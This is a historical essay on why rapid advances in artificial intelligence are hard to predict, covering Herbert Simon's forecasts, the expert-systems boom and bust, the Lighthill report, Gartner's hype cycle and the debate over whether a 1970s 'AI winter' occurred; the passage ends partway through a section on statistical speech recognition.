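# Why AI's take-offs are hard to see coming, and how the "AI winters" shaped what people expect

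## What it means for a field to take off, and for it to have a winter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines perform tasks that people use intelligence to do. It dates from the mid-1950s, and since then researchers and the public have misjudged how fast it would progress, sometimes expecting too much and sometimes too little. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. By 1985 machines were nowhere near able to do this. After 2012 neural networks, an approach that much of the field had set aside, began to improve faster than almost anyone had expected.

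The historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon's sentence in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* as an example of how badly the early practitioners overestimated their methods. The sentence comes from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay Simon wrote for a business school's tenth anniversary, and the rest of the essay is more careful. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, points out that Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would do with them. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected a firm to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers would be faster at both tasks. Langlois thinks this account of who does which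 work has held up remarkably well.

Simon's technical forecast is harder to judge. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within ten years, though he thought duplicating eyes, hands and legs was much further off. Langlois says that whether machines had duplicated the brain's problem-solving even by 2002 depends on what counts as duplicating. Simon judged generously, maintaining in a 1994 magazine interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess.

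Simon belonged to the school of symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. Its members wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules of logic. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI specialists, and according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column, all four favoured the symbolic approach. The school's main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists, such as a physician's rules for diagnosing an infection. A neural network instead consists of many simple connected units and learns the strengths of the connections from data, so nobody has to write the rules.

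### Dating a take-off

A take-off is the start of a lasting rise in what a field can do that is faster than most informed observers expected. Some writers on AI use the word only for a rapid move to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly everything. The first definition is broader and applies to any field and any level of ability.

To date a take-off, a historian needs a measure of performance that stays the same over the years. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems, such as a collection of photographs to label. The historian also needs documents from before the rise that show what informed people expected, because afterwards many people remember having seen it coming. The rise also has to last for years, because a single good result can come from luck or from a task that happens to suit one program.

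Chess shows why the earlier expectations matter. In 1957, Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) recounts that it took until 1997, and vastly more powerful computers, for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The win came thirty years later than forecast, though many people remember it as sudden. The date of a famous first marks when a machine crossed a threshold, but progress up to that point may have been slow, steady or quick.

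Because a rise has to last to count as a take-off, nobody can date a take-off while it is starting. In its first year it looks the same as an isolated good result, so anyone who announces one then is forecasting that the rise will continue. A take-off can also have two plausible dates, the year performance began to climb and the year most people noticed. The gap between them is a rough measure of how badly observers missed it.

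The definition also makes every take-off a surprise. If a take-off must be faster than most informed observers expected, then most informed observers will have failed to predict every take-off in every field, however good their judgement. Their failure to predict one in AI therefore proves nothing about AI researchers in particular. Fields can differ in how many people missed the advance, by how many years, and whether the few who predicted it had good reasons or had simply been predicting it every year.

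### Money, attention and progress

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations are disappointed. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that two winters appear in the field's own histories, one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, dates the start of the later one to the late 1980s and disputes that the earlier one affected the field as a whole.

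People use "winter" for a fall in money, a fall in attention and a halt in technical progress, and these need not happen together. A fall in money can also be limited to one area of research. In 1966 a scientific panel called ALPAC published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. Yet Haigh describes the 1960s as a decade of generous military funding for AI at MIT and Stanford.

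Attention can also diverge from funding. Haigh looked up the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's index of words in English-language books and found that its use stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually describe as a golden age. Word counts in books are a crude measure of attention, since a book may be published years after its author took an interest in the subject, but they at least measure something other than grants.

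Galanos objects that the winter metaphor treats AI as a single technology, when it is a bundle of applications that kept progressing while trust and funding were low. Otherwise, he argues, the present resurgence could not have happened. His argument shows that some useful work continued, but not how much more researchers would have done with better funding. He also objects that seasons recur, so anyone who speaks of an AI winter half suggests that another will come.

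A winter is defined only by funding and interest, so a take-off can begin during one. Funding can also grow without a take-off. In the early 1980s, money poured into expert systems in what Haigh calls a spectacular bubble, which then burst.

### Four ways a judgement can turn out

A person can expect a rapid advance or dismiss the possibility, and the advance then either comes or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

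| | The advance came when predicted | The advance did not come when predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The observer expected it | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The observer did not expect it | Missed take-off | Correct dismissal |

Simon's 1960 forecast was a false alarm, and advising a company at the time to keep planning for human staff in 1985 was a correct dismissal. The chess forecast was also a false alarm, because a computer won only after the predicted date. For most of the field, the rise of neural networks after 2012 was a missed take-off.

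Dates matter just as much for sceptics. Langlois sets Simon against critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers could never do what human brains do. By 1985, a critic who had said "not within 25 years" had been proved right. A critic who had said "never" also looked right, but the failure of Simon's forecast hardly tested that much larger claim.

An example with invented numbers shows why one has to count all four outcomes. Suppose two observers each judge 100 claims that a rapid advance is near, 10 of which are true. The first dismisses all 100, so she is right 90 times but misses every take-off. The second raises the alarm over 8 of the 10 true claims and 18 of the 90 false ones. He is right 80 times (8 correct alarms and 72 correct dismissals), so he does worse on a simple count of right answers. More than two thirds of his alarms are false.

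But only his judgements are informative. When he raises the alarm, the chance of a real advance is 8 in 26, or about 31 percent. When he dismisses a claim, the chance is 2 in 74, or about 3 percent. When she dismisses one, the chance stays at the initial 10 percent. Critics can get the wrong picture from accurate examples. One who collected only false alarms would rank her far above him, and one who collected only missed take-offs would rank him far above her.

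Real cases are harder to count than this, because the four kinds are not equally well recorded. False alarms leave statements that people can quote later. Haigh recounts that when the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge told a colleague he planned to tell the story of AI through its failed ideas, she replied that it would be a very long book. Missed take-offs are noticed because they change the world, and people then look for who should have seen them coming. Correct dismissals leave almost no record, since few people write about an advance that sensible colleagues doubted and that never came.

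The choice of field also affects the count. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that computer scientists of Simon's era also made overoptimistic predictions about graphics, databases, scientific computation and communication by computer, which engineers eventually met and surpassed. Some of these predictions may still have come true late, which would make them false alarms by the strict test. Even so, a reader who knew only the AI forecasts would wrongly conclude that bold predictions about computers in 1960 nearly always came to nothing.

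### Expectations as causes

A forecast about a technology can affect the technology, because people who believe it may fund the work, join it or build a career on it. The sociology of expectations studies how shared beliefs about a technology's future influence money, careers and research in the present. Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues (2006) brought the approach together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate visions of advanced AI, summarises their central claim that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying although nobody has yet demonstrated its practical value. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations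 in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, find that expectations influence decisions at every scale, from national policy to a single scientist's choice of what to measure. Promises can also become obligations, a process Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, describes as the conversion of promises into requirements.

The claim is about likelihood, and many promises fail even with every advantage. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied these dynamics since 2002, observes that early hype often far exceeds what a technology finally delivers. Borup and Konrad note that expectations can collapse more or less suddenly and then lose their power to coordinate people. On this view, Simon's sentence was a false statement about the future. It was also a public act in 1960, in a field whose health, as Haigh puts it, depended on persuading wealthy sponsors that spectacular success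 was close. Researchers therefore had reasons to make such forecasts that had little to do with accuracy, though this doesn't show that Simon was insincere or that his sentence brought in any money.

### Chronology, 1956 to 2026

- 1956: The founders of AI meet at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States.
- 1960: Simon forecasts that machines will be able to take over all human functions in organisations in much less than 25 years.
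- 1966: The ALPAC report appears, and American funding for machine translation dries up.
- 1973: In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill publishes a report against ambitious AI research. The US Congress bars the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without direct military relevance.
- Early 1980s: Funders pour money into expert systems.
- Late 1980s: The expert-systems bubble bursts, and faith in AI and funding for it dwindle.
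- 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov.
- 2012: A neural network wins a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large neural network.
- 2026: *The Compulsory Imaginary* applies the sociology of expectations to essays that project a new civilisation from advanced AI.

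## How promises bring money into a field and disappointment takes it out

A researcher who asks for money has to describe something that does not exist yet. If the sponsor agrees to pay, the description goes into a plan, and the researcher then has to produce what was described. Van Lente's 1993 thesis centres on how promises become requirements in this way, and the repeated sequence is called the promise–requirement cycle.

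Van Lente followed this conversion at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, he studied a single research project, where expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. In membrane technology, which uses thin films to separate substances, he traced how a community grew up around a technology that was still only a possibility. His largest case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. He argues that the conversions at these scales affect one another. For example, once a government had joined the television race, a laboratory manager would have a good reason to ask for money for better screens.

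When a field depends on outside money, one full turn of the cycle runs like this:

1. Researchers promise a future ability, usually as the answer to a problem the sponsor already has.
2. Sponsors accept the promise and pay, which shelters the work from rivals for the same money.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. Vague talk of intelligent machines turns into a specification with a deadline.
4. Sponsors judge progress against the specification, so a useful result can still count as a failure.
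5. If the work falls short, sponsors lose faith in everything that carries the same label, including projects that met their goals.

Van Lente's central claim is about the conversion itself, not what happens after a shortfall. A shortfall may drive sponsors away, but they can also lower the target or pay for another attempt.

Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who told him that hype could harm their research because people came to expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. These statements are consistent because a grant goes to whoever wrote the proposal, while disappointment hurts the whole field. A researcher who doesn't exaggerate loses money without stopping others from exaggerating.

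### What expert systems promised

In the late 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began a project to automate the work of human specialists. His first program, Dendral, guessed a compound's structure from its chemical formula and readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecular fragments by mass. A later program, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Feigenbaum's group then separated Mycin's reasoning component from its medical rules. This left an empty "shell", Emycin, which could apply rules from other specialities.

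A "knowledge engineer" filled a shell by interviewing a specialist, writing candidate rules and running them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly capable professional. This promise was attractive because specialists were scarce and expensive.

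A program called XCON, also known as R1, seemed to prove him right. John McDermott, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build. Its first release had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained that XCON had cut months from delivery times. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

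DEC estimated the savings itself. They also came from a task that suited expert systems, because a computer maker knows which of its own parts fit together. A physician or a loan officer works with much less certain knowledge, so success at DEC was weak evidence that the systems would succeed elsewhere.

Investors were less cautious. The AI researcher Peter Hart, who started an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. Two more grew out of MIT and sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, a programming language popular among AI researchers.

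### Fear of Japan

Governments supplied much of the money. In the early 1980s Japan was pursuing its Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme that aimed, among other things, to build machines people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a campaign to present the project as an economic threat to the United States. He warned that Japan would overtake American computing, as it had overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future."

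Communications of the ACM judged the campaign hugely successful. Invoking Japanese competition also lowered the standard of proof, because an American official did not have to be sure that expert systems would work, only to fear that they might work for Japan first. Britain started its own research programme, Alvey, and European governments started one called ESPRIT.

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising direct military applications. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. It chose self-driving vehicles as a test case, which turned a general promise about machines that see and reason into a specific one that anyone could check.

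Fear of Japan also brought money to Cyc, the most ambitious project of the period. Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, worked on it at an industrial consortium that the US government sponsored to counter the Japanese. He wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to keep learning on its own from books and newspapers, and he estimated that writing down the first encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years.

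### The warning of 1984

By 1984 some of the people who benefited from this money were nervous. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin, Texas, the Yale professor Drew McDermott opened a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. XCON's designer, also named McDermott, sat on the same panel. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

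Drew McDermott described a worst case five years ahead. In it, autonomous vehicles fail and Strategic Computing collapses. The Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails, and large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". The phrase plays on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), a blog post from a German research institute, dates the term to this conference, but McDermott's wording shows that people were already using it.

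He then made a forecast that turned out to be wrong: "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen." He thought even a milder version was unlikely. He raised the subject because he wanted colleagues to prevent a winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public."

The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would cost the field its funding, and how. Roger Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about big business. Companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, and many of their members had no training in AI beyond a book. Schank expected these groups to produce less than their employers hoped. He predicted that company presidents would then complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, over the heads of the officials who understood the research.

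John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He considered that they might be wrong about which tasks AI could perform, how much training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded or how often finished systems made mistakes. He thought that customers who discovered the truth would be better informed and would still have something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for. But when someone in the audience asked which expert systems besides his own were in successful use, he named several outside DEC and conceded that he did not know how the companies were using them.

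Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, predicted many failures and enough successes to keep the government interested. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had funded research on understanding speech from 1970 to 1975, and that severe cuts had followed when people perceived it as a failure. Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil", citing strong support for the new programmes, including the enthusiasm of the agency's head. That kind of support can end when the head of an agency leaves.

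### Why the warning changed so little

The panel described the danger correctly but mostly underestimated how likely it was. The man who described the winter thought it unlikely, the official from DARPA expected funding to grow, and the designer of the field's most famous product denied that disappointment would drive sponsors away. Anyone who listened to the whole panel could reasonably have carried on as before.

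The warning also came late. DARPA had already promised Congress military applications, so that requirement remained even for researchers who softened their claims in 1984. Each researcher also had little to gain by refusing the money. A DARPA representative had told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank himself had founded a company at about the time he became frightened by the boom. He told the audience that his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he now admitted that he hadn't.

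Ohlander was not sure that anyone could do much to soften a downturn. "We're pretty much riding the whirlwind," he said.

Few of the people whose expectations mattered were at the panel. One audience member, who worked for a very large company, said he was probably one of the few business people still there. His group of four was choosing modest applications and trying to drop the term "AI". Some firms were therefore lowering expectations on their own, but McDermott and colleagues record no plan for the field to do so together, and nobody on the panel had the authority to impose one.

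### How the boom ended

Companies that bought expert-system software found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC, whose systems were still the most widely publicised, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would have cost DEC about $6 million a year. DEC claimed to save far more than that, $40 million, so XCON may well have paid for itself. Most companies had smaller savings to cover the cost of maintenance, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

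This was close to what Schank had predicted about corporate AI groups. He had also predicted that company presidents would turn the Pentagon against AI. Haigh does not report that happening, but DARPA had disappointments of its own. At the end of 1987 it abandoned the autonomous land vehicle, the flagship project of its Strategic Computing programme. Speech recognition, which had lost its funding in the 1970s, progressed well under the same programme, but DARPA's leaders still moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing.

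Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed alongside disappointment. Sponsors can also lose interest in a promise before they know whether researchers will keep it. Ohlander, relying on what colleagues had told him, thought that DARPA had sacrificed its earlier speech research programme because people wanted to do new things. He noted that most of the agency's AI work had survived.

The makers of Lisp workstations lost their market in the same period, as cheaper general-purpose computers became fast enough to run Lisp well. Their failure added to the number of AI companies in trouble, though it is weak evidence of whether expert systems worked.

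Drew McDermott was right about the vehicle, the start-ups and the loss of corporate interest, and his five-year horizon was about right too. Taken literally, though, Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the apocalypse was happening just as McDermott had described it goes too far. Japan cut its research budgets, as HIIG notes, but its government did not immediately get out of computing. Cyc also survived and moved to a private company in 1994, although Lenat never obtained the single consistent body of knowledge he had wanted.

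### Why databases prospered and expert systems did not

Missed promises do not have to lead to an AI winter. Ohlander told the panel that he had spent about three years at a Navy procurement command, where practically every computer development project he looked at ran into trouble. Projects ran over budget and finished late, and many failed, but the government kept buying because enough of the projects succeeded.

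AI had less to fall back on, and its funding was not as diverse as it looked. By 1984 the Army, Navy and Air Force were all starting AI programmes alongside DARPA's, but the money came from one government, and much of it depended on the same belief about what expert systems could do. The research needed costly machines and scarce specialists, and the field had few finished products whose users would have defended it.

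Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in tables and let users combine them to answer questions. Like expert systems, relational databases began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the software. Work on each technology earned a Turing Award. The database companies then thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

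According to Haigh, expert systems failed because customers had difficulty building the skills to use them. A database company could sell the same program to a bank and an airline, which both already had records to put in it. The buyer of an expert-system shell first had to get rules from its own specialists, and then keep those rules up to date. Both products required skilled staff, but the work of running a database was much more ordinary.

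The labels probably mattered too. The computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran warned the 1984 panel that AI would be blamed when people without the necessary skill failed to analyse what a specialist knew. He complained that the meaning of "AI" had shrunk to expert systems, then to rules, then to any program written in Lisp. With such a broad label, one company's bad project could count against everyone's research. This comparison can suggest reasons for the bust but cannot measure how much each one mattered, because the person who chose the two technologies knew how each had turned out.

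### Gartner's hype cycle

In 1995 the consultancy Gartner introduced the hype cycle, a general model of enthusiasm and disappointment. Its curve of expectations climbs from an initial trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more gently to a plateau where the technology is in productive use. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine observe in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to guide investment by showing how far a technology has developed. Scholars of expectations instead study hype to learn what expectations cause people to do.

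On Gartner's curve, the bust of the 1980s was a stage that expert systems had to pass through before reaching productive use. In the promise–requirement cycle, the outcome depended on what researchers promised, to whom, and how sponsors reacted. Expert systems fit the second account better, because their industry declined and never regained its former standing. The phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence" at its peak in the late 1980s, but its use then fell faster.

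A single case can't settle whether the hype cycle model works in general. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies age, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

Gartner's placement of individual technologies has also been an unreliable guide to AI. Its 2016 curve for emerging technologies did not include deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as Analytics India Magazine noted with surprise. A neural network had won the image-recognition contest four years earlier. Gartner may have counted deep learning under a broader heading. The curve did include self-driving vehicles, near the peak, and Gartner had raised its estimate of how long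 they would take to become mainstream from 5–10 years to more than 10.

In June 2019 a HIIG post applied Gartner's hype cycle to AI as a whole. It described the rises and falls since the 1950s as a series of these cycles and called it only "quite possible" that the field was already in late summer, with a new winter threatening. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and interest in AI grew far beyond its 2019 level. Gartner's curve has one peak and one recovery, but AI had already been through several of each, so the post needed several cycles to cover its history. The curve can fit almost any history if a new cycle can start whenever interest returns.

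Even a well-fitted curve could not date a take-off, because the curve tracks expectations and a take-off is a rise in what the technology can do. According to Communications of the ACM, by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Neural networks won the image contest two years later. Someone who correctly placed AI in the trough in 2010 could not have told from the curve whether recovery was two years away or twenty, or whether it would come at all.

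The answer also depends on whose expectations we measure. Galanos argues that hype moves from one social group to another rather than simply fading through cycles of disillusionment. It can move when researchers rename their methods, or when people without technical training take up the subject. Investors may then be losing interest in the subject just as government officials discover it, and a curve of total attention would hide both changes.

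Peaks are hard to identify for the simpler reason that earlier figures don't show whether a fall will continue. Suppose newspapers publish 100, 300, 600 and then 500 articles about a technology in successive years. An analyst in the fourth year can call the 600 a peak and advise clients to wait for the trough. That advice will look wise if newspapers publish 200 articles in the fifth year, but if they publish 900, the fall was only a pause and the analyst will have told clients to stay out during the largest rise so far.

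## What the AI winters stopped and what continued

Histories of AI usually describe two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began around 1987. The evidence for the later one is good. The case for the earlier one rests mainly on a 1966 report on machine translation, a 1973 British report and a change in American law, each of which affected different people.

### Machine translation after 1966

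The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the ALPAC panel to assess progress in machine translation, and its report led to the end of American funding for that research. The cut was severe, but it affected only one branch of research and came eight years before the supposed winter. Other AI research was well funded. ARPA (later DARPA) spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to Communications of the ACM, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

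Donald Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, pointed out that the panel's chairman, John Pierce, was research director of Bell Laboratories and knew the subject. He wrote that, whether or not the panel was right, linguists and computer scientists could be confident it had not judged lightly. Michie, who had headed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, thought British AI had received much worse treatment.

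### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of scientific research at British universities. In the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, known for his work on fluids. He presented his survey as a lay person's view of AI after two months of reading and conversation, and later charged the SRC for 39 full days. The SRC published the survey with comments by four other scientists, and the collection is usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

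Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mostly of building robots. By automation he meant machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters. He found respectable progress in the first two areas, along with frequent disappointment. He could not find good reasons to pay for robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Without the bridge, he argued, AI was not a single field, because automation was closer to control engineering, and the modelling work to neurobiology, than they were to each other.

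One of Lighthill's technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a mathematical proof has several possible moves at each step, so the number of sequences it must check multiplies. If there are ten possible moves each time, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. He concluded that this growth quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster machines. Theoretical computer scientists strengthened the objection. Haigh reports that when AI researchers applied the new mathematics of computational difficulty to their central problems, many turned out to be of a kind that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

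In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) investigated why Lighthill's verdict was so harsh. Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He once waited sixteen months to publish a paper on the sound made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. Given that outlook, he was unlikely to admire robots that had no practical use.

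Agar also found that the SRC had given this apparently independent report a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) summarises this finding more strongly, as "quite a strong steer", and Haigh writes that the report's whole purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's finding is consistent with Haigh's claim but does not establish it.

Michie gives another reason to doubt the process. The SRC's own computing committee had reviewed machine intelligence and recommended more support for it, and the SRC published that recommendation in June 1972. Flowers had read a draft of the review before he commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. According to Michie, nobody referred Lighthill's report to the SRC's governing council, so the SRC was formally still committed to expanding the work. He also recalls that Lighthill visited Edinburgh in 1972 and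 asked to see its robot, Freddy, but did not want the project's leaders to operate or explain it.

The Freddy project ended in February 1973, two months before the report came out. Copies had already circulated within government, so the report harmed Edinburgh before it was published. Michie says that funding collapsed and that trained researchers went abroad, the most gifted first, but he doesn't say how many left. According to an overview attached to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

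Lighthill remembered the result differently. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. Both men were defending their own past. A review for the research council that year recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, so the reviewers evidently thought the place was worth building up but didn't have enough of either.

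Edinburgh was Britain's most important centre for AI research, and losing much of it was a national setback. It is much less clear that the report reduced funding in other countries. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* described the report's purpose as helping the SRC decide on applications for support, a British administrative matter. American researchers did take notice, and Nils Nilsson of the research institute SRI and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973. But the agencies that funded them were already under pressure from Congress.

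### The American restrictions

ARPA had been an unusually easy sponsor. It funded a few well-connected groups without formal competition or specific deliverables. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He sent the university a great deal of funding and later rejoined its faculty.

During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. In 1973 (Haigh's date), Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took on more responsibility for basic research. AI researchers could still get money from the Pentagon, but they had to give a military reason for it and accept more conditions.

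ARPA's support for a robot project at SRI ended, and Peter Hart, one of the project's researchers, moved into expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. Haigh does not say whether the new law caused that loss. Speech recognition also lost its ARPA funding during the decade. Meanwhile, Carnegie Mellon, which had received less than MIT and Stanford in the 1960s, had won substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Haigh gives no yearly totals for AI, so his account does not show how much total funding fell.

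### Was there a general winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the growth in membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown by more than 20 percent a year, slightly faster than in the four years before the report. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

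The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence two years later.

These figures measure interest and are poor evidence of research money or jobs. A SIGART member received news and abstracts but did not need a grant or a research post. The group's bulletin described a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought that AI might be relevant to them. There were also more computing students. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in one year at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 a decade later. MIT could have dismissed half its AI researchers without noticeably changing SIGART's membership. Mentions in books are even weaker evidence, because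 some of the books were attacks on AI.

Haigh's figures are good evidence that interest kept rising. That is enough to rule out a general winter, which means a fall in both interest and funding. The leading American laboratories may still have lost substantial funding, and the damage in Edinburgh is well documented. Haigh presents his two sets of figures as a first step. A fuller test would compare research budgets and staff numbers at many universities, including those that never had a large ARPA contract.

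The older account has defenders, but most of them took part in the events. Michie was already writing about an "AI winter" in 1990, but he meant one in Britain. Some people had argued that AI kept growing around the world, so Lighthill could not have brought about the failures he predicted. Michie replied that growth in America or Japan was no comfort to British researchers and sponsors who had invested ten years in the work. He cited a 1982 study by the historian of science James Fleck in support. This is a good defence of the claim that Britain had an AI winter, but it doesn't show that the winter was international.

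### Who wrote the history

Haigh thinks the 1970s got their reputation partly because researchers at the laboratories that lost most were also the most widely heard. Only a few institutions had ever received ARPA's informal contracts, and their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. At the 1977 conference, six of the nine invited papers came from Herbert Simon, his former students, one of their students, and the founders of the MIT and Stanford laboratories. Teaching was just as concentrated. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford.

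The best-known insider histories, by Michael Wooldridge, Nils Nilsson and Margaret Boden, follow the rise and fall of government funding. Nilsson had worked at SRI, where the robot project lost its funding. He and his colleagues may well have remembered their own laboratories accurately, but readers are mistaken when they take those memories to describe everyone doing AI, including lecturers at smaller universities who never had an ARPA grant to lose. Agar notes a surprising lack of general histories of AI by professional historians of science, who might have looked for such people.

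In 1984, Drew McDermott and his fellow panellists still discussed an "AI Winter" as something that might happen. Haigh observes that people have since increasingly applied the term to the 1970s, more in online summaries than in scholarly work. Counting the 1970s as a winter makes the history look like a regular pattern of two collapses, but even in the United States only the later one was general.

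### The slump after 1986

Both funding and interest fell during the later winter. Funding declined as the expert-systems market collapsed and DARPA moved its money elsewhere. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 to its lowest point around 1999. Attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, leaving fewer opportunities for graduate students and newly qualified researchers.

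But attendance overstates the loss of research. By 1984 the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show, so some of the people who later stopped coming had come to sell software or recruit staff. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. In 1991, as companies that had hired AI graduates were closing, a model curriculum from two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, included AI and robotics among ten subject areas for all computer science students, though with only nine hours of lectures.

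South Korea was an exception to the slump seen in the United States. Its AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, which relies on a 2018 article by Y. Shin. This growth shows that governments could draw different lessons from expert systems. Historians writing in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, so there may be other exceptions that few English-language readers know about.

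### What advanced while the money was short

In 1972 Lighthill listed reading handwriting, recognising speech and translating languages among the goals that mattered to industry. He called handwriting "incomparably more difficult" to read than print, and said progress on speech and translation had been very disappointing. Between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, researchers made important advances in all three.

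In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM tried to recognise speech using statistics, without any knowledge about the world. Most AI researchers had assumed that a program needed a great deal of such knowledge to process language. They liked to compare "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". To find the verb in each sentence, a program apparently needed the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

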